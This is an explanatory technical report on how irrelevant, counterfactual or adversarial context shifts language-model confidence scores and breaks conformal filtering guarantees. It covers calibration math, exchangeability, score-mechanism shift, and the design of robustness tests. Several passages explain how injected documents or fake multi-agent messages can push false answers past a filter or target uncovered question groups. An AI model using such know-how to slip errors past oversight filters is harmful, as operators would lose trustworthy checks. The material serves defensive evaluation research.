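# How irrelevant and misleading context affects confidence-based filtering of language model outputs

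## What is a confidence filter, and how does added text reach it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can make false statements that usually look just like their true ones. A common safeguard is to give each output a confidence score $s$, a number meant to track how likely the output is to be correct. A confidence filter compares this score with a threshold $\tau$, releasing the output if $s > \tau$ and withholding it otherwise. Whoever runs the system picks $\tau$, usually using examples that people have already marked as right or wrong. A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but also withholds more good answers.

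Many systems give the model more than the question, such as search results, company documents, or messages from other models. All the text the model receives before it writes is its context. The context affects the confidence score as well as the answer, so adding a document can move an answer above or below the filter's threshold even if the question stays the same.

### What the filter withholds

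The simplest filter withholds whole answers. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one in which a small statistical model (a logistic regression) combines the language model's rating of its own confidence with a label for whether the supplied documents contain enough information to answer the question. The system declines to answer when the combined score falls below a threshold.

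All-or-nothing filtering suits short answers. A paragraph of biography may get the profession right and the birth year wrong, and withholding all of it wastes the good part. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, study a filter that works on single claims. One program splits the output $y$ into atomic claims $c_1, \dots, c_k$, a scoring function $f$ gives each claim a number, and the filter keeps

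$$C'(y) = \{\, c_i : f(c_i) > \tau \,\}.$$

The last step merges the remaining claims into a paragraph. The procedure can delete claims but not correct them, and at a strict threshold it may delete all of them.

With multiple-choice questions the filter can instead keep a set of candidate answers. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, score each option by one minus the probability that the model gives it, and keep every option whose score is at most a calibrated limit $\hat\tau$:

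$$C(x) = \{\, y : p(y) \ge 1 - \hat\tau \,\}.$$

The limit comes from conformal calibration, which sets thresholds on held-out labelled questions so that a stated error rate holds for new questions of the same kind. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses the resulting answer sets to decide whether a group of debating models should act on its answer or escalate the question. Under the policy Hu and Su test, the system commits to an answer if it is the only one in the set, and sends the question to a human if the set contains two or more. A confident mistake does more damage here than in a chatbot because nobody looks at the answer before the system acts on it.

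### Where the score comes from

Some methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives every possible next token a probability. For a response $r$ of $N$ tokens to an input $x$, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, write the probability of the whole response as a product:

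$$P(r \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(r^n \mid r^{<n}, x),$$

where $r^{<n}$ stands for the tokens before the $n$-th. Multiplication punishes length: ten tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.35. The usual correction raises every factor to the power $1/N$, which brings that example back to 0.9. More elaborate versions give extra weight to the tokens that carry the meaning.

A single response shows little about what else the model might have written. Predictive entropy takes $B$ sampled responses to the same input and averages their negative log-probabilities:

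$$PE(x) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \ln P(r_b \mid x).$$

The value is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. Because the value measures uncertainty, a filter that uses it passes whatever falls below the limit rather than above it.

Entropy over word sequences has an obvious defect. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three different sequences, and a model that wavers among them is not uncertain about anything that matters. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the procedure. It starts by sampling $N$ answers, typically ten. A second model, which judges whether one text follows from another, then compares them, and two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. The share of samples in group $k$ serves as that group's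 probability $p_k$, and the score is the entropy of those shares:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k.$$

If all ten samples mean "Paris", $H$ is 0. If eight mean "Paris" and the other two name two different cities, $H$ is about 0.64. If all ten name different cities, $H$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Sampling repeatedly takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

Agreement scores need only the sampled texts, which makes them usable with commercial models that do not reveal token probabilities. They start from a similarity $w_{ij}$ between each pair of samples. One of the measures that Soudani and colleagues test reduces to one minus the average similarity:

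$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} w_{ij}.$$

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten gets a perfect score on both semantic entropy and agreement. This flaw matters a great deal when the prompt includes documents.

Another measure, verbal confidence, is a figure that the model states when asked. The prompts in *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, call for a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and divides the probability of the token "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". For open models, Joren and colleagues use a sampled version that takes more computation, with 20 answers per question and five rounds of checking. For proprietary models, they ask for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

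The remaining kind of score comes from comparing a claim with a reference text using an entailment model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Chen and colleagues apply the model to the whole reference at once and also sentence by sentence. Their "conservative" sentence-level rule counts a claim as supported only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it, while their averaging rule takes the mean over all sentences that support or contradict it. They also prompt ordinary language models to score claims, with or without the reference in the prompt. The small entailment models did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computation, but they also depend most on the reference being correct.

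### What retrieval puts into the context

Most of the added text in these experiments arrives through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents for the question and places them in the model's context. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) describes RAG's two parts. A retriever turns the question $q$ and every document $d$ into vectors and ranks the documents by the dot product $\vec{q}\cdot\vec{d}$. A generator, the language model, then receives the question and the top few documents and writes the answer. The paper's collection held about 21 million Wikipedia passages.

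The dot product measures closeness in meaning, and a passage can be very close to a question without answering it. If someone asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse, a passage on the colour of Joséphine's horse will rank high. Liu and colleagues sort passages into four kinds by their relation to the correct answer. The samples below are shortened from one of their examples, a question about the party of the American president who entered the Paris climate agreement. The counterfactual passage was invented for this report to complete the set.

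| Kind of passage | Relation to the answer | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Supports the correct answer | President Barack Obama, a Democrat, championed US entry into the Paris Agreement. |
| Related but unhelpful | On the topic, without the answer | Governments have negotiated over global climate policy for decades. |
| Irrelevant | No bearing on the question | A sourdough loaf needs a lively starter and a long rise. |
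| Counterfactual | Supports a wrong answer | President George W. Bush, a Republican, took the United States into the Paris Agreement. |

The names vary between papers. Cuconasu and colleagues call the related but unhelpful kind "distracting", and Liu and colleagues call it "relevant".

Gold and counterfactual passages are both on topic and specific, and both answer the question, so only someone who already knows the right answer can tell them apart. The filter of Joren and colleagues labels a context sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it. They deliberately allow that answer to be wrong, because a running system has no answer key. A lone counterfactual passage therefore counts as sufficient, just as a gold one does.

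People can add text to a model's context without special access to the model. They can publish a web page that a system finds when it searches the web, or add a file to a shared document store that a system searches. Where several models work together, each model's messages become context for the others. Hu and Su simulate this with invented six-turn conversations, in which each turn resembles "Mary: I think this answer is (B)."

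Harmful text can also get in without an attacker. Cuconasu and colleagues found that the retriever's highest-ranked passages lowered accuracy when they did not contain the answer. They also found that random documents could raise accuracy by up to 35%, but *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reports that this effect vanishes for several modern models, so it seems unwise to count on it. In Liu and colleagues' tests with two standard retrievers on Wikipedia, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy exceeded 0.4 for each of four small open models. That figure describes calibration with documents present and does not show how much the documents contributed to the gap.

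Joren and colleagues compared how often 2024 models declined to answer questions with and without retrieved documents, though they measured the models' own refusals rather than a separate filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without the documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents often contain the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient and they should have declined. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context may raise a model's confidence.

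### The routes from added text to the score

Added text can affect the model that writes the answer, the model that scores it, or both. In one setting that Chen and colleagues allow for, the scorer receives only the question and the claims. A misleading passage can still lead the writing model to include a false claim, but it has no further influence on the score. The scorer has to judge the claim from what it learned in training, so whether the filter stops the error depends on how plausible the claim looks without any evidence.

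Added text can also change the reference that the scorer checks the answer against, without changing the answer itself. Under the conservative entailment rule, one false sentence anywhere in the reference is enough for the scorer to mark a true claim as contradicted. A false claim passes if one sentence in the reference supports it and none contradicts it. Withholding retrieved documents from the scorer would prevent this, but it would also remove the evidence an entailment scorer needs to work.

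Added text can affect token probability, entropy and verbal confidence by both routes at once, because the same model writes and scores the answer with the same context in its input. With retrieval, Soudani and colleagues define the input $x$ as the question $q$ together with the context $c$, so every $P(r \mid x)$ above becomes $P(r \mid q, c)$. Changing $c$ can therefore change every factor in the product even when the model writes the same answer.

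Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model must name the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*. Its context includes a gold passage naming Rigel VII and two counterfactual passages naming two other planets. With an ordinary prompt, the model chose one of the false planets, Omicron Persei 8, and gave a verbal confidence of 80%. A filter with a 70% threshold would have passed that answer.

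### Two ways to fail

A filter can pass a wrong output or withhold a correct one, and added text can cause either. Hu and Su give an invented example where both happen on the same question. Calibration has set the rule "keep every answer with probability at least 0.42". When the model answers alone, it gives the correct option a probability of 0.55, so the set of kept answers includes it. After the model reads messages from other models that all assert the same wrong option, the probability of the correct option drops to 0.25 and that of the wrong one rises to 0.70. The set now contains only the wrong answer, and a system that acts on single-answer sets would act on it.

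For claim filters, Chen and colleagues measure the two harms separately, as the fraction of false claims that the filter keeps and the average share of true claims that it keeps. Both measures are needed because a filter that deletes every claim would score perfectly on the first, and by the usual convention its empty output counts as factual.

The damage depends on how the added text affects the order of the scores. Suppose a right answer scores 0.7, a wrong one scores 0.4, and the threshold is 0.55. If a document adds 0.2 to both scores, both answers pass, but raising the threshold to 0.75 blocks the wrong one again. If the document instead moves the right answer to 0.5 and the wrong one to 0.8, every threshold that blocks the wrong answer also blocks the right one. Of the two standard measures of a confidence score, expected calibration error (ECE) compares the level of the scores with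 actual accuracy, while AUROC depends only on how often right answers outscore wrong ones. An operator who knows that scores have risen therefore also needs to know whether their order has changed before expecting a new threshold to help.

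## What does a calibrated threshold guarantee, and which assumption does added text break?

Conformal calibration gives operators a rule for setting the threshold. A theorem guarantees that, for any language model and any scoring method, the filtered output will contain no false claims with at least a probability the operator chooses. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, and it depends on an assumption that text added after calibration can break.

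### Calibrating a claim filter

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the procedure behind the claim filter that Chen and colleagues study. The procedure starts from a calibration set of $n$ questions, which can be small. Mohri and Hashimoto took 50 inputs from each of three datasets and checked GPT-4's answers by hand. For each question, the filter splits the model's output into claims and scores them with $f$, and someone then marks each claim true or false. A claim counts as true if a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia, supports it, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the reference and the labels.

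The next step reduces each labelled output to a single number, the lowest threshold above which all its claims are true:

$$r_i = \inf\{\tau : \text{every claim } c \text{ in output } i \text{ with } f(c) > \tau \text{ is true}\}.$$

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes this as the score of the highest-scoring false claim in the output. An output without false claims gets the lowest value on the scale.

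The operator sorts the $n$ values from lowest to highest, picks a tolerable error rate $\alpha$, and takes as threshold $\tau_\alpha$ the value in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In statistical terms this is the $k/n$ quantile. The filter keeps the claims of a new output that score above $\tau_\alpha$, and the theorem states

$$\Pr(\text{every claim that the filter keeps is true}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

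In this example, nine calibration outputs have the values 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.84, and the target is 80%. Then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth value is 0.71. A new output has four claims, one of them false. The last two columns show what the filter does with these claims before and after someone adds a misleading passage to the context.

| Claim | Original score | Score with the passage | Originally | With the passage |
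|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.93 | 0.93 | Kept | Kept |
| True | 0.80 | 0.80 | Kept | Kept |
| False | 0.64 | 0.78 | Withheld | Kept |
| True | 0.40 | 0.40 | Withheld | Withheld |

Without the passage, two claims pass the filter, and both are true. The passage raises the false claim's score from 0.64 to 0.78, so it passes too. A threshold of 0.79 would still remove the false claim and keep the two true ones. If the passage had raised its score to 0.85, any threshold that removed it would also have removed the true claim at 0.80.

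The proof ranks the score of the new output's highest-scoring false claim against the nine calibration values. We don't yet know which claim this is, but if the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, the claim's score is equally likely to take any of ten positions: below all nine values, between two neighbouring ones, or above all nine. In eight of these positions, the score is no higher than the eighth value and the filter removes every false claim, so the probability of success is 8/10. The formula contains $n+1$ because the new output also takes a place in the ranking.

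Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that if removing claims can only make an output safer, the probability of success is at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, so the filter is not much more cautious than the operator asked. Small calibration sets restrict the choice of target. With nine outputs, no target above 90% is available because the formula would require a tenth value, and a 95% target needs at least 19 outputs.

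### What the percentage refers to

The 80% in the example applies to whole outputs. On average, at least 80% of filtered outputs contain no false claims, and the others may each contain several. The share of individual claims that are true could be higher or lower than 80%.

A filter that withheld everything would meet any target, because an empty output satisfies the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter reduced a biography of a Colombian high jumper to an admission of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) gives the example of a question about how often people need the shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, but with better scores and a guarantee of only 63%, the filter could keep almost all of it.

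The proof doesn't assume that the scores are good, so the guarantee holds even for one of Mohri and Hashimoto's scorers that assigns random numbers. Poor scores make the filter delete more true claims along with the false ones. A more sensible scorer counts how many of five freshly sampled answers contain the same claim. Using it, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4 biographies free of false claims from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. The guarantee does require that the model add no new claims when it merges the surviving ones into a paragraph, because the filter has already run by then.

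The probability is also an average over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. Once nine outputs have fixed the threshold at 0.71, that threshold has its own true success rate, which need not be 80%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that this rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ and $\lceil\alpha(n+1)\rceil$.

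In the example these are 8 and 2. The mean is 80%, but the standard deviation is 12 points, and about one calibration set in five would give a threshold that succeeds less than 70% of the time. With 999 calibration outputs, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples into a calibration half and a test half, and found that success rates varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. A loss of a few points after adding text may therefore be due to chance if the experimenter calibrated on a few dozen examples.

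### Prediction sets for multiple-choice questions

The same procedure sets the limit $\hat\tau$ for multiple-choice questions. Here $\hat\tau$ is the $k$-th smallest of the correct options' scores across the calibration questions. The theorem guarantees that the set of kept answers includes the correct option of a new question with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Coverage is the share of questions for which this happens.

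In a multiple-choice question, added text breaks this guarantee by lowering the correct option's score below the threshold, as the other models' messages did in the invented example with a threshold of 0.42. In a claim filter, it does so by raising a false claim's score above the threshold. A claim filter can meet the guarantee trivially by returning nothing, while a multiple-choice set can do so by including every option.

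Real thresholds can be much looser than 0.42. When Hu and Su set one threshold for four open models at a 90% target, it admitted any option with a probability of at least 0.000388, so it excluded a correct option only when the model gave it almost no probability. The threshold was this low because three of the four models gave the correct option a probability below 0.001 on 12% to 21% of the questions, and admitting 90% of the correct options meant including some of those.

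Coverage is a poor measure of accuracy on the answers a system acts on. If the correct option is in the set for 90 of 100 questions, and 40 of the 100 sets contain a single option, all ten misses could be among those 40. A system that acts only on single-option sets would then be wrong a quarter of the time, even though the 90% coverage guarantee still holds.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, derive a separate bound for this quantity, the probability that an answer is correct given that the system answers at all. Their system withholds answers with high uncertainty scores. Apart from a small-sample correction, the bound is

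$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{\Pr(\text{answered} \mid \text{correct}) \times \Pr(\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{answered})}.$$

If a model is right 60% of the time, and the filter passes 50% of all answers and 75% of the correct ones, the bound is $0.75 \times 0.6 / 0.5$, or 90%. Xu and colleagues treat the model's accuracy on the calibration set as exact, so the bound is approximate when the set is small. Unlike coverage, this guarantee depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores were random, the filter would pass the same share of correct answers as of all answers, and the bound would equal the model's overall accuracy of 60%.

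### Why the same question can get a different score

All of these probabilities depend on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy it. In the claim-filter example, exchangeability made the ten positions equally likely.

Added text breaks the assumption by changing the scores. Suppose the operator calibrates on answers that the model wrote without documents, and misleading passages later enter the context. Even if the questions come from the same source, the passages raise the scores of false claims in new outputs but not in the calibration outputs, so a new score is more likely to rank high among the calibration scores than low. In the example, the passage raised the false claim's score by 0.14. If the highest-scoring false claim in each of the nine calibration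 outputs had risen by the same amount, four of the nine would have ended above 0.71 instead of one.

If the operator calibrates with passages that the same retriever fetches from the same collection, the examples are exchangeable even when many of the passages are useless, because the calibration values already reflect the harm those passages do. The assumption breaks when the mix of text changes after calibration, for example when someone uploads a file to the document store, an engineer replaces the retriever, or a model that used to answer alone starts to receive messages from other models.

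Chen and colleagues calibrate their threshold on the assumption that the retriever always returns a reference from which the correct answer follows. The resulting guarantee does not cover a system whose retriever sometimes misses or whose documents are sometimes false. They mention that exchangeability can also fail for reasons unrelated to documents, such as differently phrased questions, a new model writing the answers or a new program splitting them into claims. In their robustness test, they replace true claims in the finished outputs with distractor claims, which are plausible false statements generated for the test. This breaks exchangeability directly, without putting a misleading passage in the model's context.

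Errors do not necessarily increase when the assumption fails. Added text might lower the scores of false claims, which would make the old threshold stricter than necessary. In Hu and Su's experiments, coverage rose slightly above its target when the other models' messages all supported the correct option. An operator who has only the calibration data cannot tell which way the scores have moved.

### Counting what a shift costs

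Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift, meaning that the distribution of the input $x$ stays the same between calibration and use, but something in the surrounding context changes the distribution of the score for a given $x$. In covariate shift, the more familiar case, the questions change (from general knowledge to medicine, say) but the model scores each question as it did before. The usual correction for covariate shift gives more weight to calibration questions of the kinds that have become more common, so it changes nothing in a score-mechanism shift, where the mix of questions stays the same.

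The other models' messages could also be counted as part of the input $x$, since the model reads them, and the change would then be an ordinary covariate shift. Hu and Su accept this but keep the narrower definition because the guarantee is presented as a statement about questions, and because an attacker who writes the messages can keep changing them, which leaves no fixed distribution to correct for. The second reason is convincing for attacks but less so for accidents, since a document store that slowly fills up with outdated pages does have a distribution that someone could sample from. Hu and Su also tested only messages from other models, so extending the definition to retrieved passages is an inference, though a natural one.

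We can find the effect of such a shift on coverage by comparing two scores for each question, $s_0$ when the model answers alone and $s_1$ when it answers with the added text. Each score is one minus the probability the model gives the correct option. A question is covered if its score is at most $\hat\tau$, the threshold set during calibration, which stays the same in both cases. The letters in the table stand for shares of all questions.

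| | Covered with added text | Not covered with added text |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered alone** | $A$ | $B$ (pushed out) |
| **Not covered alone** | $C$ (pulled in) | $D$ |

Coverage is $A+B$ when the model answers alone and $A+C$ with the added text. The loss is the difference between the two, $B-C$:

$$\Pr[s_0 \le \hat\tau] - \Pr[s_1 \le \hat\tau] = \Pr[s_0 \le \hat\tau < s_1] - \Pr[s_1 \le \hat\tau < s_0].$$

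When all the other models asserted the same wrong option, Hu and Su counted 19.8% of questions pushed out and 3.2% pulled in, a net loss of 16.6 points. (Their text calls the first figure a share of the covered questions, but the sum only works if both are shares of all questions.)

The identity holds however far the scores move and in whichever direction. A small movement can lower coverage if it takes the correct option's score across the limit and out of the set, while a large movement that stays on one side of the limit has no effect. The model can also change its preferred answer without lowering coverage, as long as the correct option stays in the set. The loss is a net figure, so gains on some questions can offset losses on others. If added text pushed the correct option out of the set on 20% of questions and brought it in on another 20%, measured coverage would not change, although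 40% of questions would have been affected.

Hu and Su state the identity for prediction sets, but the same counting works for claim filters if $s$ is the score of the highest-scoring false claim in an output. Added text can then push $s$ above the threshold by raising the score of an existing false claim or by leading the model to write a new one. Losing true claims does not count as an error, so if a passage lowers their scores until the filter deletes every claim, the empty output still satisfies the guarantee.

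### An average promises nothing to a chosen group

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over questions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor whose predictions come with a 95% guarantee. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the total, the predictions could be wrong for all of them, right for everyone else, and still meet the guarantee.

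How bad things can get for a group depends on its size. Let the group make up a share $\delta$ of all cases. The errors inside it cannot outnumber the errors overall, so

$$\delta \cdot \Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{group}) \le \alpha, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{group}) \le \frac{\alpha}{\delta}.$$

With a 90% target, the error rate can reach 20% in a group containing half of the questions and 100% in a group containing a tenth of them.

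By the same inequality, a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases would require an overall guarantee of 99.5%, which would make the predictions very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better without further assumptions about the data. They also restate an older result for numerical predictions, that a guarantee for each individual case requires intervals of infinite expected length when the cases vary continuously.

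Cherian and colleagues found this unevenness in short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They counted a filtered biography as acceptable if it contained at most three false claims. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with the number of views a person's page received, and outputs were substantially less likely to be correct when the subject was probably rare in the model's training data. Their alternative lets the threshold depend on features of the prompt and the response. It meets the target for every group specified in advance by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also enforces its guarantee separately for each group.

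A guarantee of this kind covers only the groups on the list, and only while calibration and test examples within each group remain exchangeable. Someone who adds text after calibration can target a group that isn't on the list, such as the questions on which the model is least confident. If coverage fails on every question in a group that makes up 5% of the total, overall coverage falls by at most 5 points, and an operator who watches only the average could easily attribute that drop to chance. Hu and Su checked whether coverage was already low in the group most exposed to such an attack, the questions whose correct option only just clears the threshold. It was 87% against a target of 90% when the models answered alone, so the much larger loss under pressure came from the added messages.

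## How is a robustness test built and scored?

Hu and Su could attribute the lost coverage to the added messages because they had also tested the same questions without them. Most robustness tests are based on this paired design. The experimenter asks a model a question, records the answer and its confidence score, then changes the context and repeats this with the same question, model and scorer.

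Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the kept set includes the correct answer for 90 of 100 questions without an added passage and for 83 with one, because the passage removes the correct answer for eight questions and adds it for one. If the passage had no real effect, each of these nine changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. Comparing 90 with 83 as if they came from different sets of questions would put the chance of a difference at least that large at about 15%. The paired comparison is called McNemar's test, and *Reasoning Shift* (2026) uses it to compare how often a model states its highest confidence in different contexts.

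The experimenter also has to decide whether the model writes a new answer in the changed context. If it does, the test reflects actual use, but the score may fall because the new answer is worse. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore keeps the response constant and varies only the format of the instructions, so any change in the score comes from the scoring and not the answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the response constant in its test of guardrails, which are models that label a query or a response as safe or unsafe. The guardrail judges each response first with the question alone and then with retrieved documents added. In multiple-choice tests the options never change, so the experimenter can measure the probability of the correct option in both contexts.

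A model may also change its answer when nothing in the context has changed. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a model answered 198 hard science questions three times each under identical conditions, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question disagreed. The paper also counted 2,436 answers that changed after a model saw which answers other models had chosen. Of these, 1,342 also changed when the model reconsidered the question alone. Only 960 met a strict definition of conformity, in which the model keeps its answer when reconsidering alone but switches to another model's answer after seeing it.

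A test that samples its answers therefore needs a rerun with the same context, to measure how many answers flip anyway. Liu et al. and She et al. reduce the problem by setting the temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most probable token.

### Irrelevant and related documents

The early tests measured accuracy, not confidence. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence, such as one giving a neighbour's shoe size, to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. They varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it shared a name with the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. They also checked by hand that the sentence left the answer unchanged. The combinations gave 58,052 test problems, but because these all come from the same 100, they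 provide much less independent evidence than 58,052 unrelated problems would.

Shi and colleagues scored the results in two ways. Micro accuracy is the share of all variants that the model solves, while macro accuracy is the share of original problems for which it solves every variant. If each problem has ten variants and a model solves nine of them, its micro accuracy is 90% and its macro accuracy is zero. Dividing either figure by the model's accuracy on the unaltered problems gives a normalised accuracy, which adjusts for problems the model couldn't solve even without the distraction. Of the problems they could solve in their original form, the models of the time solved no more than 18% consistently across all types of irrelevant sentence.

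Tests of retrieval systems add whole documents instead. She et al. pick five Wikipedia passages at random for each query and repeat the draw five times, so that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky passage. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang et al., 2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval systems, includes a condition in which the retriever runs as usual but searches an irrelevant database.

A random passage can contain the answer by chance. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) keeps a window of up to 256 tokens that includes the answer, then adds 128-token segments from unrelated texts until the context reaches a set length. It excludes any segment that contains the answer word for word, but this check misses paraphrases.

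Related but unhelpful documents need a stricter check because they are more likely to contain the answer. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on long real documents, searches for documents on the same topic as the one that holds the answer. It discards a candidate if a language model can answer the question from the candidate's title and abstract. The remaining documents must pass an automatic search for the answer's wording, a limit on word overlap with the source, and a human check.

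### Passages written to a set type

Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write passages that support a wrong answer to a particular question, because searching does not reliably find them. They gave the model a definition and examples of each kind of passage, asked for five candidates at a time to encourage variety, and kept the last three. Their related but unhelpful passages come in three versions. One mentions the right person or thing without the needed fact, another gives the right kind of fact about someone or something else, and the third gives only general background.

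In the main comparison, the model answers once with the gold passage alone and once with the gold passage plus two passages of a single kind. The passages appear in random order because a passage's position can affect how a model uses it.

This comparison changes both the kind and the amount of text, since one passage becomes three. The irrelevant condition partly controls for the amount because it also has three passages. If counterfactual passages do more damage than irrelevant ones, the number of passages is unlikely to be the reason. The gold passage is always present, so this comparison doesn't test what happens when the retriever misses it.

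The marking rule may also hide some of the damage done by a counterfactual passage. Liu and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere in its text, so a response that names both the right answer and the false one would pass. A counterfactual passage makes such responses more likely because it supplies a second candidate, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often they occur.

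Other tests vary how similar the added text is to the evidence. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) places one gold record in a context of 300 records, about 20,000 tokens. The other records range from unrelated filler to entries about people who share a surname with the subject of the gold record. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) instead varies the amount of added text, raising the number of related but unhelpful passages from zero to ten and measuring the entropy of the output at each step. This design can show whether the effect grows with the number of passages, but each added passage also makes the context longer.

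### Invented messages from other models

Hu and Su use six versions of their invented conversation. The speakers are unanimously wrong, unanimously right or divided, each with and without a cue that they have authority. The unanimously right versions serve as a control, because coverage should fall there too if the mere presence of a conversation disturbed the scores. None of the six versions uses a conversation about an unrelated topic, so the test does not measure the effect of a neutral exchange of the same length.

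*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) first selected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 runs. It then showed the model made-up answers attributed to other models, all supporting the same plausible but wrong answer. Chance is unlikely to explain a switch to a wrong answer, since a model that was wrong 10% of the time would get 30 in a row right only about 4% of the time. But accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall, so the test cannot detect answers changing from wrong to right. It also leaves out questions the model is unsure about, which Hu and Su expect an attacker to choose.

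### Distractor claims placed in the output

Chen and colleagues put distractor claims into finished outputs. To make each one, they give GPT-5 nano the question, the reference text and a true claim, and prompt it to turn the claim into a false statement that a model could plausibly have produced. They then ask GPT-5 nano whether it might have produced that statement itself, and generate another if the answer is no. The remaining distractor claims replace 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test outputs, and a set with no replacements is the baseline.

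Adding distractor claims simulates one possible result of misleading context, an output with more false claims. It does not test whether, or how often, a misleading passage would produce such an output. It also leaves the reference given to the scorer unchanged. In a real system, the scorer's reference might well include the false passage that misled the writing model, so a scorer that handles distractor claims could still fail when the passage itself is present.

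Replacing claims can also change how often the guarantee holds. Suppose a scorer lets through one false claim in 20. After filtering, an output that started with one false claim has a 95% chance of containing none, and an output that started with five has a 77% chance, if the claims pass independently. The success rate would fall by 18 points even though the scorer was as good as before. That drop should matter to an operator who has promised error-free outputs, but it would not be evidence that added text had changed any scores.

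### What the measures count

No single measure covers everything an operator needs to know, and some can improve while the filter gets worse.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | The gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over bins | Whether right answers outscore wrong ones |
| AUROC | How often a right answer outscores a wrong one | A shift that moves all scores alike |
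| Error among accepted outputs | Wrong outputs as a share of those that pass | Good outputs that the filter withholds |
| Share accepted | Outputs that pass | Whether they are right |
| Empirical factuality | Filtered outputs without a false claim, including empty ones | Whether anything useful is left |
| Power | The average share of true claims kept | False claims that pass |
| Non-empty rate | Outputs with at least one claim left | Whether the claims are true |
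| Coverage gap | The fall in coverage after adding text | Gains and losses that cancel out |
| Flip rate | Verdicts that change with the context | Whether the change was for the better |

To calculate ECE, the experimenter sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of its answers that are correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

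This only makes sense for scores on a probability scale. It suits verbal confidence, but someone would have to convert semantic entropy to a probability first. AUROC needs only an order:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where the two scores belong to a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties usually count as half, and this matters for verbal confidence because models tend to state round numbers.

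Both measures are noisy in small samples. Liu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.035 for their datasets of 800 questions and ±0.08 for the one with 150. On the smaller dataset, a drop of 0.05 in AUROC could easily be due to chance.

Empty outputs can inflate empirical factuality. If $r$ is the non-empty rate and $q$ the share of non-empty outputs that contain no false claim, then

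$$\text{empirical factuality} = (1-r) + rq.$$

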